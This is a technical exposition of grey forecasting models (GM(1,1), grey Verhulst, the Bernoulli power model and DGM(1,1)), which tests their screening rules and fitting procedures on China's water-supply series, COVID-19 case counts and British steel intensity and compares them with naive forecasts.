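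Wei and Xie prove that the slopes always match for equally spaced data. Each area equals the background value minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every regressor changes the intercept but not the slope. For yearly data the constant is half the first observation, here 22.40, so the area for 2012 is 67.10 − 22.40 = 44.70. The new intercept, 38.90, is the starting level of the yearly series, so the forecasts are 38.90 × e^(0.1246k), with k = 0 in 2011. They are 72.5, 82.1 and 93.0, about 0.8% below those of GM(1,1), and there is no need to convert totals back to yearly values.

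On this reading, GM(1,1) is a slightly roundabout form of a respectable statistical method. Its running total approximates an integral, the area under the series, using rectangles one year wide. For a flow such as water supply, the total of the yearly figures is exact. The approximation matters for quantities measured at a single moment, such as a population.

Wei, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Parameter estimation for grey system models*, compared integral matching with gradient matching in simulations of linear and non-linear models, varying the sample size and the amount of noise. Integral matching gave better estimates and was less sensitive to measurement error. They take this to explain why grey models use accumulation so widely.

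The result is a reason to prefer accumulation to gradient matching, but Evans and Gu compare accumulation with ordinary curve fitting. Exponential regression doesn't difference the data either. An analyst who already knows the solution is an exponential can fit it by taking logarithms, without estimating a derivative or an integral.

With four usable values, even the advantage over gradient matching is small. Take a simple form of gradient matching that regresses each yearly change on the average of the two neighbouring values, with no intercept. If the water figures for 2012 to 2015 each had an independent error of typically 1 unit, the estimated growth rate would typically be off by

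- 0.84 percentage points with GM(1,1)
- 0.86 with exponential regression
- 0.89 with gradient matching

Gradient matching, like the drift forecast, relies almost entirely on the first and last values. In a series of four, those two values contain most of the information about growth. But with twelve usable values and slow growth, the typical error of GM(1,1) or exponential regression would be about a third smaller than gradient matching's. So integral matching helps least on the very short series for which Deng's followers recommend grey models.

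Accumulation may be more useful when growth isn't exponential. *On unified framework for nonlinear grey system models* (2021) extends the analysis to non-linear models such as the grey Verhulst model. When one of these models is rewritten for the original series, the running total remains, unlike in GM(1,1). The result is an integro-differential equation, in which the rate of change depends on both the accumulated past and the present level. Integral matching can estimate such an equation and its starting value together. A standard non-linear grey model needs a separate rule for the starting value and a final differencing step, which is likely to reduce accuracy, according to the paper.

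## Checking whether a series suits the exponential form

GM(1,1) fits a constant percentage growth rate to any series, so the forecaster has to judge whether such growth describes the data fairly. Grey modellers use a few numerical rules for this. Series with wild swings or values close to zero fail these rules, but a straight line passes, and so does China's "other water supply" series, despite its 35% jump in 2011.

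### The screening rules

*Progress of Grey System Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2012) defines GM(1,1) for at least four non-negative values that follow "the law of grey exponent", meaning their running totals grow roughly exponentially. Grey-system researchers check this with two ratios.

The smoothness ratio divides each value by the total of all the values before it:

ρ(k) = x(k) / y(k−1)

*The GM(1,1) Model Optimized by Using Translation Transformation Method and Its Application* (Liu and Yang, 2015) treats a series as smoother when the ratio of each value to the sum of all earlier values is smaller, but sets no limit on that ratio. The usual textbook condition, called quasi-smoothness, is that the ratio falls every year and stays below 0.5 from the third value on. Taken literally, this excludes every steadily growing series, because the third value would have to be smaller than the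 average of the first two. Even the series that Liu, Hu and colleagues use to demonstrate GM(1,1) (2.874, 3.278, 3.337, 3.390, 3.679) fails, because the ratio for its third value is 3.337 / (2.874 + 3.278) = 0.54. The condition makes sense only from the fourth value on, where it rules out steady growth of more than about 23% a year.

The class ratio divides each value's predecessor by the value itself, so growth gives a ratio below 1. With n observations, every class ratio should lie between

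e^(−2/(n+1)) and e^(2/(n+1))

Grey authors usually credit this interval to Deng. For five observations it runs from 0.717 to 1.396.

| Year | Water supply | Smoothness ratio | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 44.80 | | |
| 2012 | 44.60 | 0.996 | 1.004 |
| 2013 | 49.94 | 0.559 | 0.893 |
| 2014 | 57.46 | 0.412 | 0.869 |
| 2015 | 64.50 | 0.328 | 0.891 |

The water series passes the class-ratio test easily, and passes the smoothness test if the planner starts at the fourth value.

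Another rule limits the development coefficient a, which the planner knows only after fitting the model. The rule appears to go back to *The Range Suitable for GM (1,1)* (Liu and Deng, 2000). In their Chinese university textbook *灰色系统理论及其应用*, Liu and Xie (2008) also list the model's applicable range among the results they were the first to propose. Liu and Yang give the limits in the table below and combine them with limits on the average fitting error. The growth figures in the table follow from e^(−a).

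| Size of a | Recommended use | Yearly growth at the limit | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Medium or long term | 35% | 20-fold |
| Below 0.5 | Short term | 65% | 148-fold |
| Below 0.8 | Short term, with care | 123% | 2,981-fold |
| 0.8 or more | None | | |

Very few yearly series could grow twentyfold in a decade, so it seems odd to approve such a model for long-term use. The limits make more sense as a guard against the trapezoid error, which makes GM(1,1) underestimate growth even on perfect exponential data. This error lowers a forecast ten years ahead by about 2% at the first limit, 10% at the second and 38% at the third. A small a therefore means that the model can reproduce an exponential accurately, but it isn't evidence that the series will follow one.

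*The Relationship of Discrete Grey Forecasting Model DGM and GM(1,1) Model* (2014) uses a much wider range, treating all values of a between −2 and 2 as usable. As a screening rule, this excludes almost nothing, because an exact exponential always produces an estimate within that range, however fast it grows. *The characteristics analysis of SCGM(1,1) model and the new grey modeling methods* (Zhang and Chen, 2004) divides the values of a into suitable, unsuitable and prohibited zones, but for a variant of the model.

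### What the class-ratio test measures

When a series grows at a constant rate r, every class ratio is e^(−r). The interval therefore allows steady growth or decline at any rate below 2/(n+1), a limit that gets smaller as the series gets longer.

| Observations | Fastest steady growth allowed | Fastest steady decline allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.2% | 33.0% |
| 5 | 39.6% | 28.3% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 16.6% |
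| 15 | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 9.1% |

This is a strange way to test for exponential growth. A series growing by exactly 13.3% a year, the rate fitted to the water supply, would pass with 15 observations and fail with 16, even though the extra value would only confirm the pattern. The test is also loosest for series of four or five values, where the forecaster has the least data.

The interval measures how close the class ratios are to 1, whereas an exponential series only needs class ratios that are close to one another. Ziliang (2004), in *Building grey model GM(1,1) with translation transformation*, reports a more relevant finding, that the overall trend of the class ratios and the curvature of the series both affect the model's accuracy. *Discussion on the Application Range of GM (1, 1)*, a Chinese paper, proves that the model suits positive, "concave" data best. "Concave" here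 almost certainly means curving upwards, since an exponential curves upwards whether it rises or falls.

The test can also reject a series that the model handles well. For twelve annual values, the allowed interval is 0.857 to 1.166. The water supply series for 2004 to 2015 falls below it twice, with class ratios of 0.783 in 2005 and 0.739 in 2011. Yet the exponential that Wei and Xie fitted to those twelve values had an average error of 2.3% over the next three years.

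### A straight line that passes

The series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 rises by 2 a year, so its percentage growth falls steadily, from 20% to 12.5%. The class ratios are 0.833, 0.857, 0.875 and 0.889, all well inside the interval for five observations. The smoothness ratios from the fourth value on are 0.44 and 0.35, which also pass.

The running totals are 10, 22, 36, 52 and 70, and the background values are 16, 29, 44 and 61. Least squares gives a slope of 150 / 1,129, so a = −0.1329 and b = 10.02. That is well below the 0.3 limit for long-term use. The solution is

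ŷ(k+1) = 85.4 × e^(0.1329k) − 75.4

and the yearly values grow by 14.2% a year.

| Position in the series | Straight line | GM(1,1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12.13 | +1.1% |
| 3 | 14 | 13.86 | −1.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.83 | −1.1% |
| 5 | 18 | 18.08 | +0.4% |
| 6 (one year ahead) | 20 | 20.6 | +3% |
| 7 (two years ahead) | 22 | 23.6 | +7% |
| 8 (three years ahead) | 24 | 26.9 | +12% |
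| 10 (five years ahead) | 28 | 35.1 | +25% |
| 15 (ten years ahead) | 38 | 68.3 | +80% |

There are two warning signs here, even though the fit is within 1.2% and most users would accept it. The class ratios rise towards 1 every year, and the fitted curve is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, as an exponential curve fitted to a straight line must be. Both signs are clear in exact data. In real data, a typical error of 1% in each value moves a class ratio by about 1.4%, and the last three ratios here range only from 0.857 to 0.889, so errors of 2 or 3% would usually hide the trend.

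The water series shows neither sign clearly. Its last three class ratios have no trend, and its fitting errors alternate between positive and negative. This is mildly reassuring, but three ratios and four errors are too few to establish much.

### Flat, falling and turning series

GM(1,1) fits a trend to the noise in a nearly flat series. The values 50, 49, 51, 50, 51 have no obvious direction, but the model estimates growth of 1.0% a year and forecasts 56.3 ten years ahead, higher than anything in the data. Comparing the slope with its standard error reveals the problem. Here the slope is 0.0099 and the ordinary standard error is 0.0077, so the data don't show that the series is growing. Using the last value or the average as the forecast would be safer.

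GM(1,1) works well for a series that falls by a steady percentage, as the leftover stock of a discontinued product might, but poorly for one that falls by a steady amount. If the straight line is reversed to run 18, 16, 14, 12, 10, the model fits it to within 1.7% with a decline of 14.2% a year. Five years ahead, the line reaches zero but the model still forecasts 4.7. A planner couldn't use the model to forecast when the last of a group of old wells will close, because an exponential curve never reaches zero.

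Turning points are worse, because an exponential can't change direction. The series 40, 50, 56, 56, 50 rises, pauses and starts to fall. Its class ratios are 0.80, 0.89, 1.00 and 1.12, so it passes the class-ratio test. But the background values are 65, 118, 174 and 227, and the rise and fall cancel exactly in the regression, giving a = 0. Grey authors exclude this value because it causes a division error in the spreadsheet.

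The planner can instead use b as the forecast, which here gives 53 every year, but that is still poor for a series that was falling and ended at 50. The poor fit is visible in the fitting errors, with the model 6% too high in the second and last years and 5% too low in the two between. If the values near the end had been slightly different, a would have been slightly above or below zero, and the forecast would have been equally poor, with no spreadsheet error to alert the user.

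A series that is still rising but approaching a ceiling causes a milder version of the same problem, and the grey Verhulst model is the appropriate one for it.

### Level shifts

The water supply jumped suddenly to a new level in 2011, reaching 44.80. GM(1,1), fitted to the figures for 2006 to 2010, gives growth of 8.6% a year and forecasts 36.3 for 2011, which is 19% below the actual figure. No method using only those five figures could have predicted the jump.

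The more avoidable error comes a year later, if the planner drops 2006, adds 2011 and refits the model. The class ratio for 2011 is 0.739, just above the lower limit of 0.717, so the series passes. The model then spreads the jump over the whole period, which raises its growth estimate to 16.5% a year.

| Forecast made from 2007–2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM(1,1) | 49.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
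| Actual supply | 44.60 | 49.94 | 57.46 |
| Error | +11% | +16% | +17% |

Here the fit does reveal a problem, because the fitted value for 2010 is 36.5 against an actual 33.12, while the fitted values for 2008 and 2011 are 5 to 7% too low. A plot of the five values would have shown this sooner. The planner could then find out whether 2011 brought new plants or a change in what the statisticians counted. New plants might be followed by more, but a change of definition raises the level once and gives no information about growth.

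The distortion disappears when the jump falls between the first and second values of the window, because the forecast doesn't depend on the first value. The model fitted to 2010–2014 gives growth of 9.5% a year.

### Zeros, negative values and added constants

GM(1,1) can run on data that contain zeros or negative values because it never takes a logarithm. But its fitted yearly values all have the same sign, so it can't follow a quantity that crosses zero, such as a trade balance. Values near zero are also a problem because they produce enormous percentage growth. If a balance improves by 3 a year, from −2 through 1, 4 and 7 to 10, GM(1,1) estimates growth of 67% a year. Five years ahead it forecasts 142, while the straight line gives 25. The class-ratio test correctly rejects every ratio in this series. When a value is exactly zero, that year's class ratio is undefined and the next year's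 is zero.

The usual remedy is to add a constant to every value, fit the model, and subtract the constant from the forecasts. A large enough constant always makes the series pass the test, because it brings all the class ratios close to 1, but it also changes the forecasts. If the planner adds 100 to the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, the five-year forecast drops from 35.1 to 28.7 and the ten-year forecast from 68.3 to 40.4. Both are now close to the straight-line forecasts. The model is nearly linear because it applies a small growth rate to large values, which makes the yearly increase almost constant.

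Liu and Yang instead subtract a constant. Their series is the consumption of rural residents in China, which stayed near 1,600 yuan from 1996 to 2000 and then rose to 5,908 by 2012. Plain GM(1,1) fits one curve, growing 10.8% a year, to both the flat and the fast years. Its fitted values are 34% too low in 1996 and 9% too low in 2012. Subtracting 1,149.9 yuan, which they estimate by least squares, cuts the average fitting error from 8.3% to 3.5%.

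Liu and Yang check the result against one later year. Their forecast for 2013 is 6,539 yuan, only 1.3% below the actual 6,625.5, whereas extending the plain GM(1,1) curve would have given about 5,930. However, repeating the previous year's growth rate of 13.2% gives 6,685, which is closer still and requires no model. The shifted curve's growth rate also rises, from 15.6% in 2013 to 17.1% in 2016. Liu and Yang recommend the curve only for short-term forecasts.

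The water supply series is too short to determine the constant. The three versions below all fit the 2012 to 2015 data to within 1% on average.

| Constant added before fitting | MAPE of fit | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.9% | 109.8 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 93.7 |
| +100 | 0.7% | 87.4 |

The actual supply in 2018 was 86.4, so adding 100 would have given the most accurate forecast. The planner could not have known that from the fit, and the version with the smallest fitting error gave a less accurate forecast.

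### Jeutsa and colleagues' replacement curve

In *On the Limitations of Univariate Grey Prediction Models*, Jeutsa, Kibong and colleagues (2024) argue that GM(1,1) works best on series that rise exponentially and predicts inaccurately in every other case. The second claim is too broad, because the model suits a steady percentage decline as well as it suits steady growth, and its one-year-ahead forecast for the straight line was only 3% off. The claim is fair for turning points, and for most other shapes when forecasting more than a few years ahead.

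Their remedy is a new time response function, which they report beats other improved versions of GM(1,1) on various kinds of series. This test is limited because beating other grey models doesn't show that the new model is at least as accurate as a straight line on linear data and the naive forecast on flat data, which a model designed for many shapes should be.

A more flexible curve can remove the error of forcing an exponential onto data that clearly have another shape. With five observations, though, it would have the same problem as the added constants, because the fit wouldn't show which shape the series will follow next.

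### When percentage growth is plausible

Steady percentage growth is most plausible when a quantity produces its own increase. Savings earn interest on past interest, a population with constant birth and death rates grows in proportion to its size, and a new product may spread because each user recruits others. In these cases the forecaster has a reason, independent of the five data points, to expect exponential growth.

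Water supply has no such mechanism, since existing capacity doesn't generate new capacity. It grows exponentially only if the country adds more capacity each year than the year before. A planner can check whether this is plausible by converting the percentage growth into yearly additions. The GM(1,1) curve fitted to 2011–2015 implies an extra 8.6 units of supply (0.86 billion cubic metres) in 2016 and an extra 26 units in 2025, three times as much. An engineer could say whether anyone has planned construction on that scale, which can't be calculated from the five figures.

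Even a long record may not be enough to tell whether growth is slowing. From 2004 to 2018, the water supply grew by an average of 12.2% a year. Splitting the period at 2011 gives 14.7% a year before and 9.8% after, which looks like a clear slowdown. Splitting it at 2010 gives 11.5% before and 12.7% after, a slight acceleration. The results differ because the 2011 jump counts toward the earlier period in the first split and the later period in the second.

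Uncertainty about the shape of the series has a limited effect on forecasts one or two years ahead. In the worked example, the exponential and the straight line differed by 3% after one year and 7% after two, which is no more than the ordinary scatter in many yearly series. By the fifth year they differed by 25%. A forecaster using GM(1,1) to forecast more than about three years ahead therefore needs a reason from outside the series to expect compound growth, and should compare the result with a straight line before sharing it.

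## Fitting the grey Verhulst model to growth that levels off

GM(1,1) keeps percentage growth constant, so its forecasts for a rising series never level off. In the grey Verhulst model, percentage growth falls steadily as the quantity rises, until growth stops at a ceiling. The name comes from Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician who applied the same curve to human populations in the 1830s.

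### The equation and its ceiling

The model changes the right-hand side of the GM(1,1) equation from b to b times the square of y:

dy/dt + ay = by²

For growth that levels off, a and b are both negative. Rearranging gives

dy/dt = −a y (1 − y/K), where K = a/b

K is the saturation level. While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows almost exponentially at the rate −a. When y reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. The solution that starts from the first observation is the logistic curve

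ŷ(k+1) = K / (1 + [K/y(1) − 1] e^(ak))

Because y (1 − y/K) is largest at y = K/2, growth is fastest at half the ceiling and slows after that. The curve is symmetric about that point for any choice of a and b, so it takes as long to climb from 10% to 50% of K as from 50% to 90%.

### Least squares on one week of counts

China's count of confirmed COVID-19 cases followed an S-shaped path in early 2020. Zhao, Shou and Wang (2020), in *Prediction of the Number of Patients Infected with COVID-19*, fitted the grey Verhulst model to it repeatedly, using seven, eight or nine days of data at a time. Their window from 29 January to 4 February illustrates the fitting steps, with days in place of years.

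As in GM(1,1), the change over one period replaces the derivative, and the midpoint of two neighbouring levels replaces y:

x(k) = −a z(k) + b z(k)²

This is a regression on z and z² with no intercept.

| Date | Total cases y | New cases x | Midpoint z | x / z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 7,736 | | | |
| 30 January | 9,720 | 1,984 | 8,728.0 | 22.7% |
| 31 January | 11,821 | 2,101 | 10,770.5 | 19.5% |
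| 1 February | 14,413 | 2,592 | 13,117.0 | 19.8% |
| 2 February | 17,238 | 2,825 | 15,825.5 | 17.9% |
| 3 February | 20,471 | 3,233 | 18,854.5 | 17.1% |
| 4 February | 24,363 | 3,892 | 22,417.0 | 17.4% |

With cases in thousands, the sums are Σz² = 1,472.7, Σz³ = 26,102.3, Σz⁴ = 490,489, Σ(xz) = 266.86 and Σ(xz²) = 4,653.5. Writing D for Σz² Σz⁴ − (Σz³)², the least-squares estimates are

−a = [Σ(xz) Σz⁴ − Σ(xz²) Σz³] / D = 0.2298

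b = [Σ(xz²) Σz² − Σ(xz) Σz³] / D = −0.00274

The ceiling is therefore 0.2298 / 0.00274, or about 83.9 thousand cases. The curve gives 28,234 cases for 5 February, 0.6% above the actual 28,060.

The last column of the table provides a quick check. Dividing the regression equation by z gives x/z = −a + bz, so percentage growth should fall in a straight line as the level rises, and the ceiling is the level at which that line reaches zero. In this window, growth fell only from 22.7% to 17.4%. The line reaches zero at nearly four times the largest midpoint, so estimating the ceiling means extrapolating far beyond the data.

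Like GM(1,1), the model is flawed because its regression uses whole periods while its solution uses instants. Hashem-Nazari, Esfahanipour and Fatemi Ghomi remove the mismatch by using the whole-period equation for both estimation and forecasting. In simulations with noisy data from a known Verhulst curve, *On unified framework for nonlinear grey system models* found that the usual procedure's estimates of a and b were biased even with 101 observations. Integral matching had little bias, but with only 11 observations its estimates varied more from sample to sample.

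*Improved Grey System Models for Predicting Traffic Parameters* (Comert, Begashaw and Huynh, 2020) gives a formula for computing the differenced forecast directly, but every exponent in it is one too low, so the value it labels k+1 is the fitted value for period k.

### Levels and yearly amounts

Forecasters use the model on two kinds of series and often confuse them. One is a level that is S-shaped, such as a population or the number of households with a telephone. The forecaster fits the curve directly to the level, without accumulating it, and x is the change from one year to the next. The other is a yearly amount that rises and then falls, such as sales of a product that goes out of fashion. Its running total is S-shaped, so the forecaster accumulates the series, fits the curve to the totals and then takes differences to recover the yearly amounts. An epidemic produces both kinds of series,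 since new cases rise and then fall while the total number of cases levels off.

The usual mistake is to fit the Verhulst model to the running total of a series that is levelling off. If yearly water use settles at a steady amount, its running total keeps rising by that amount every year. The Verhulst model assumes that the total itself levels off, so its yearly forecasts fall towards zero.

*On unified framework for nonlinear grey system models* compared three grey models on total water use in China's Yangtze River Delta. The Verhulst model fitted the years 2004 to 2014 best, with an average error of 0.75%. It then forecast a decline that reached 8% by 2018, while actual use stayed flat, and its holdout MAPE was 4.0%. Repeating the 2014 figure would have given a MAPE of 0.6%.

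China's "other water supply" from 2011 to 2015 shows how far apart the two procedures can be.

| Grey Verhulst model fitted to | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly supply itself | 80.9 | 107.6 | 174.3 |
| The running total | 52.1 | 36.8 | 22.9 |
| Actual supply | 70.85 | 81.20 | 86.40 |

Fitted to the yearly supply, the model gives a = 0.151 and b = 0.0047. Both are positive, so the curve has no ceiling. Its percentage growth rises with the level instead of falling, and it goes to infinity before the 2020 point. This happens because growth was close to zero in 2012 and much faster afterwards, so the fitted curve accelerates. Fitted to the running total, the model gives a ceiling of 390. The total had already reached 261 by 2015, so the forecast yearly supply has to collapse. Neither forecast is usable. The signs of a and b reveal the first error, but they are correct in the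 second fit, which can be ruled out only by knowing what the series measures.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Even when the model suits the series, the early part of a logistic curve contains very little information about its ceiling. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate of 0.5 and one with a ceiling of 200 and a rate of 0.485 stay close at first if both start at 2.

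| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 3.23 | −0.8% |
| 2 | 5.26 | 5.19 | −1.2% |
| 3 | 8.38 | 8.30 | −1.0% |
| 4 | 13.10 | 13.13 | +0.2% |
| 8 | 52.7 | 65.7 | +25% |
| 12 | 89.2 | 154.6 | +73% |

Over the first five observations the curves differ by at most about 1.3%, and few yearly statistics are that accurate. The curve with twice the ceiling has a slightly slower growth rate, which keeps the two close together. They separate only as the lower one approaches its turning point, and a forecaster would most want to know the ceiling by then.

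The COVID-19 counts show the same problem in real data. Dividing a by b for each of Zhao and colleagues' seven-day windows gives the ceiling the fit implied at the time.

| Seven days ending | Implied ceiling | Error of next-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 13,600 | 1.3% |
| 1 February | 25,500 | 7.9% |
| 4 February | 83,900 | 0.6% |
| 6 February | 50,600 | 0.4% |
| 14 February | 52,600 | 0.6% |
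| 16 February | 75,400 | 0.9% |
| 17 February | none | 0.4% |
| 20 February | 63,200 | 0.4% |

An accurate forecast for the next day is no evidence that the estimated ceiling is right. The model fitted to the window ending on 29 January forecast the next day's count to within 1.3%, yet the actual count passed its ceiling three days later. Between 4 and 6 February the estimated ceiling fell by 40%. It then stayed between 48,000 and 55,000 for more than a week, but the count passed 55,000 on 18 February.

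More data do help. *Forecasting COVID 19 Epidemic in Spain and Italy* fitted a related S-shaped curve and estimated the uncertainty by refitting it to many simulated data sets. The 95% intervals for the constants narrowed as the number of observations grew, but they assume that the epidemic follows the chosen curve, so they leave out the risk of having picked the wrong one.

### A COVID-19 forecast and its outcome

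Zhao and colleagues used data up to 20 February to forecast the final number of cases in China. They fitted the model, added its next-day forecast to the data, dropped the oldest day and refitted, repeating this until the forecasts stopped changing. Partway through the period, Hubei province began counting cases diagnosed without a laboratory test, so they forecast the total without those cases and then added a fixed 18,453 for them. Their seven-day version levelled off at 78,817 on 17 March, and the eight-day and nine-day versions at 79,780 on 22 March.

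China's National Health Commission reported about 80,900 cases by 17 March and about 81,100 by 22 March. The forecasts were 2.6% and 1.6% too low, which is good for forecasts made a month ahead. A forecast that repeated the 20 February figure of 75,465 would have been about 7% too low.

However, most of those cases had already happened when the forecast was made. The count then rose by roughly another 5,500, and the models missed between 23% and 38% of that rise. The count had passed both supposed maxima by the end of February. A few hundred of the March cases were travellers arriving from abroad, which could not have been predicted by fitting a curve to the domestic outbreak. The paper appeared in late June, when all this was known, but it checks the forecasts only against the data for 21 and 22 February.

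The best of the six versions had a MAPE of 1.65% for next-day forecasts over 23 days. Simply adding the previous day's increase to the latest count gives a lower MAPE, 1.5%, over the same days.

New cases also peaked earlier than a logistic curve allows, on 4 February, when the total was 24,363. That is about 40% of the final value that Zhao and colleagues forecast for the narrower count, whereas on a logistic curve new cases peak when the total reaches 50% of its final value.

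### Evans's study of British steel

Evans found the same asymmetry in a much longer series, the steel intensity of the UK economy from 1891 to 2012. Steel intensity is the crude steel a country consumes divided by its real GDP, here in grams per pound at 2009 prices. It rose to a peak and then fell, so Evans used its running total. The running total of the 122 yearly values had almost levelled off, so he did not face the problem of an unknown ceiling. His three fits gave ceilings of about 3,750, 3,670 and 3,800.

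The standard regression seemed satisfactory. It accounted for 88% of the variation in steel intensity, and a plot of intensity against the running total showed no obvious problems.

Plotting ln(K/y − 1) against time revealed the problem. The points should fall in a straight line if the series follows a logistic curve with ceiling K. Evans found K by trial, as he does for GM(1,1), and his straightest line accounted for 97.2% of the variation, but the points bent well away from it in the early years and slightly at the end. This pattern would not have been apparent from the high percentage alone.

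His remedy was to add a constant c that lets the curve be lopsided:

y = K [1 + (B/c) e^(δt)]^(−c)

Here B sets the starting point and δ, which is negative, sets the speed. With c = 1 this is the ordinary logistic curve. Setting the second derivative to zero shows that growth is fastest at [c/(c+1)]^c of the ceiling. Evans's best value was c = 3.18, which puts this point at 42% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the ordinary logistic curve.

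The difference matters most at the end of the series. With his coefficients, the symmetric curve peaks around 1950 and falls to 3.8 grams per pound by 2012. The lopsided curve peaks in the early 1940s and declines more slowly, to 7.2 grams. The observed values for 2003 to 2012 were between 5 and 12.

Evans supports his trend-fitting method by comparing its t-value of 54 with 49 for the standard method. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, so a large one suggests a precise estimate. The 54 belongs to the intercept of his line; the t-value for the growth rate is 64. But the formula used for these t-values does not account for correlation between errors in running totals, and the bend in the plot means that errors keep the same sign for years. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.9, the true standard errors would be about four times as large as the formula gives.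 The growth rate would still differ clearly from zero, but the gap between 54 and 49 would not be evidence that his method is better.

Forecasts are a better test. Evans fitted the lopsided curve to data up to 2002, forecast 2003, added the actual 2003 value and refitted, then repeated this year by year to 2012. The one-year forecasts were close except in 2009, when the steel industry was in deep recession. He reports that forecasts four years ahead were not much worse.

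Evans regressed the actual values on the one-year forecasts to look for systematic error. Perfect forecasts would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. He found 1.28 and −2.40, neither significantly different from those values, and concluded that the errors were random. But with only ten points, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.4 to 2.1, so the test could have detected little except a gross error. Evans had also chosen the lopsided curve after seeing the data up to 2012, and he gives no naive forecast for comparison. The study is fair evidence for the curve on a century of data, but it isn't evidence about series of four or five values.

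### The Bernoulli extension and its instability

Grey modellers usually get a lopsided curve another way, by replacing the square in the Verhulst equation with an adjustable power:

dy/dt + ay = by^γ

This is the grey Bernoulli model, also called the GM(1,1) power model. An exponent of 0 gives GM(1,1), and an exponent of 2 gives the grey Verhulst model. When a and b are negative and γ is above 1, the ceiling is (a/b)^(1/(γ−1)). The equation's solution is exactly Evans's curve, with γ = 1 + 1/c, so his steel model is a Bernoulli model with an exponent of about 1.31.

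For any fixed exponent γ, least squares gives a and b as before, with z^γ in place of z². The forecaster then tries many exponents and keeps the best. In the Yangtze test, *On unified framework for nonlinear grey system models* tried every value from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 and chose the one with the smallest forecasting error. Because this choice used the holdout years, the 1.3% holdout error for total water use isn't a true forecast error. Even so, it was larger than the 0.6% error from repeating the last value.

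For the region's municipal sewage, the same search gave an exponent of exactly 1. The two terms of the equation then merge, leaving exponential growth of 2.8% a year. The published constants are both 0.014, but any other pair that adds up to 0.028 would give identical forecasts.

The regression becomes unstable well before the exponent reaches 1. Its two regressors, z and z^γ, point in nearly the same direction, so a change in one coefficient can almost cancel a change in the other. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of GM(1,1) power model on vector transformation*, prove that the condition number depends on the ratio of the columns' lengths and the angle between them. Changing the units can even out the lengths, as it did for GM(1,1), but does not change the angle.

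For the running totals of the water series, the angle between the two columns is 14.6 degrees when the exponent is 2 and only 1.8 degrees when it is 1.1. The standard errors of a and b are therefore about 4 and 32 times as large, respectively, as they would be if the columns were at right angles. Guo and colleagues rotate the columns apart before solving, and report that this completely removes the instability. Rotation can make the arithmetic stable, but the data still contain almost no information for telling the two coefficients apart.

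Another remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squared errors. Xiao, Gao and Rao (2025), in *Improved elastic net algorithm*, apply it to a power model with several explanatory variables, where correlation between the variables makes the instability worse. They report steadier estimates and better forecasts of yearly air pollution in Beijing and Shanghai. The penalty also introduces some bias, because it pulls the coefficients towards zero whatever their true values.

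The exponent is also hard to find. *SGD Algorithm Based Parameter Optimization of the Improved GM(1,1) Power Model* (2026) reports that existing search methods converge slowly and can settle on a value that is better than nearby values but not the best overall. It proposes a search that gets stuck this way less often. For a series of five values, a better search wouldn't help much. Five values give only four equations for three constants, so most exponents can be made to fit well, and the one that fits best may do so only because of noise in a single year.

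## Choosing among the variants of GM(1,1)

Most variants of GM(1,1) change one step of the calculation, and many add another constant to estimate from the data. Five observations give four equations, and a and b already use two of them. A variant with two more constants can therefore match the last four values perfectly, whatever they are.

The table applies the simpler variants to China's "other water supply" from 2011 to 2015, except where another period is given. The actual supply in 2018 was 86.4.

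| Variant | Fault it addresses | Quantities added | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GM(1,1) | | 0 | 93.7 |
| Background weight of 0.51 | Trapezoid error | 1 | 94.0 |
| Curve through the last total | Old starting point | 0 | 93.8 |
| DGM(1,1) | Biased growth rate | 0 | 94.0 |
| Window 2012–2015 | Outdated data | 1 | 94.5 |
| Window 2010–2015 | Too few data | 1 | 86.3 |
| Window 2004–2015 | Too few data | 1 | 90.0 |
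| Fractional order 0.9 | Constant percentage growth | 1 | 89.7 |
| Fractional order 0.8 | Constant percentage growth | 1 | 85.6 |
| One time term | Constant percentage growth | 1 | 93.7 |
| Two time terms | Constant percentage growth | 2 | 85.9 |

### Background weights and starting values

The ordinary background value gives the opening and closing totals equal weight. Some variants replace it with

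z(k) = λ y(k−1) + (1 − λ) y(k)

and search for the best λ. No search is needed for an exact exponential with growth rate r, because the weight that removes the trapezoid error is 1/(1 − e^(−r)) − 1/r, or roughly 1/2 + r/12. For the water series that is 0.51, which hardly changes the forecast. If an optimiser moves the weight far from one-half on a slowly growing series, it is probably fitting noise.

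In *Time Series Forecasting via Elastic Optimal Adaptive GM(1,1) Model*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) included a model with an optimised weight in a test on China's GDP. The model's error was at most 4.2% in each year from 2015 to 2020, but 48% in 2021. They do not explain the jump.

Other variants change the solution's starting point. The standard curve passes through the first running total. *Grey Power Models Based on Optimization of Initial Condition and Model Parameters* describes a version by Dang and colleagues that passes through the last one, because they reasoned that recent data matter more. A third rule chooses the starting value by least squares, which adds one quantity to estimate. Five observations are enough to estimate it, but on the water series the three rules give forecasts for 2018 within 0.1 of one another. Wei and Xie proved that the first observation has no influence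 on the forecast under any of the three rules.

### The discrete model

The discrete grey model, DGM(1,1), does without the differential equation. It regresses each running total on the one before:

y(k+1) = β₁ y(k) + β₂

If a series grows by a constant factor q, each running total equals the first value plus q times the previous total. Plotting each total against the previous one therefore gives a straight line with slope q, and least squares returns β₁ = q. DGM(1,1) thus removes the bias of GM(1,1) without adding a constant. On Zhou and Li's powers of e, GM(1,1) forecasts the seventh value 39% too low, while DGM(1,1) forecasts it exactly.

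The gain is tiny when growth is slow. On the water series, β₁ is 1.1328, so growth is 13.28% a year instead of 13.27%. *A novel discrete grey seasonal model and its applications* (2020) calls β₁ the "development coefficient", which can be confusing. In that convention, a value above 1 means growth.

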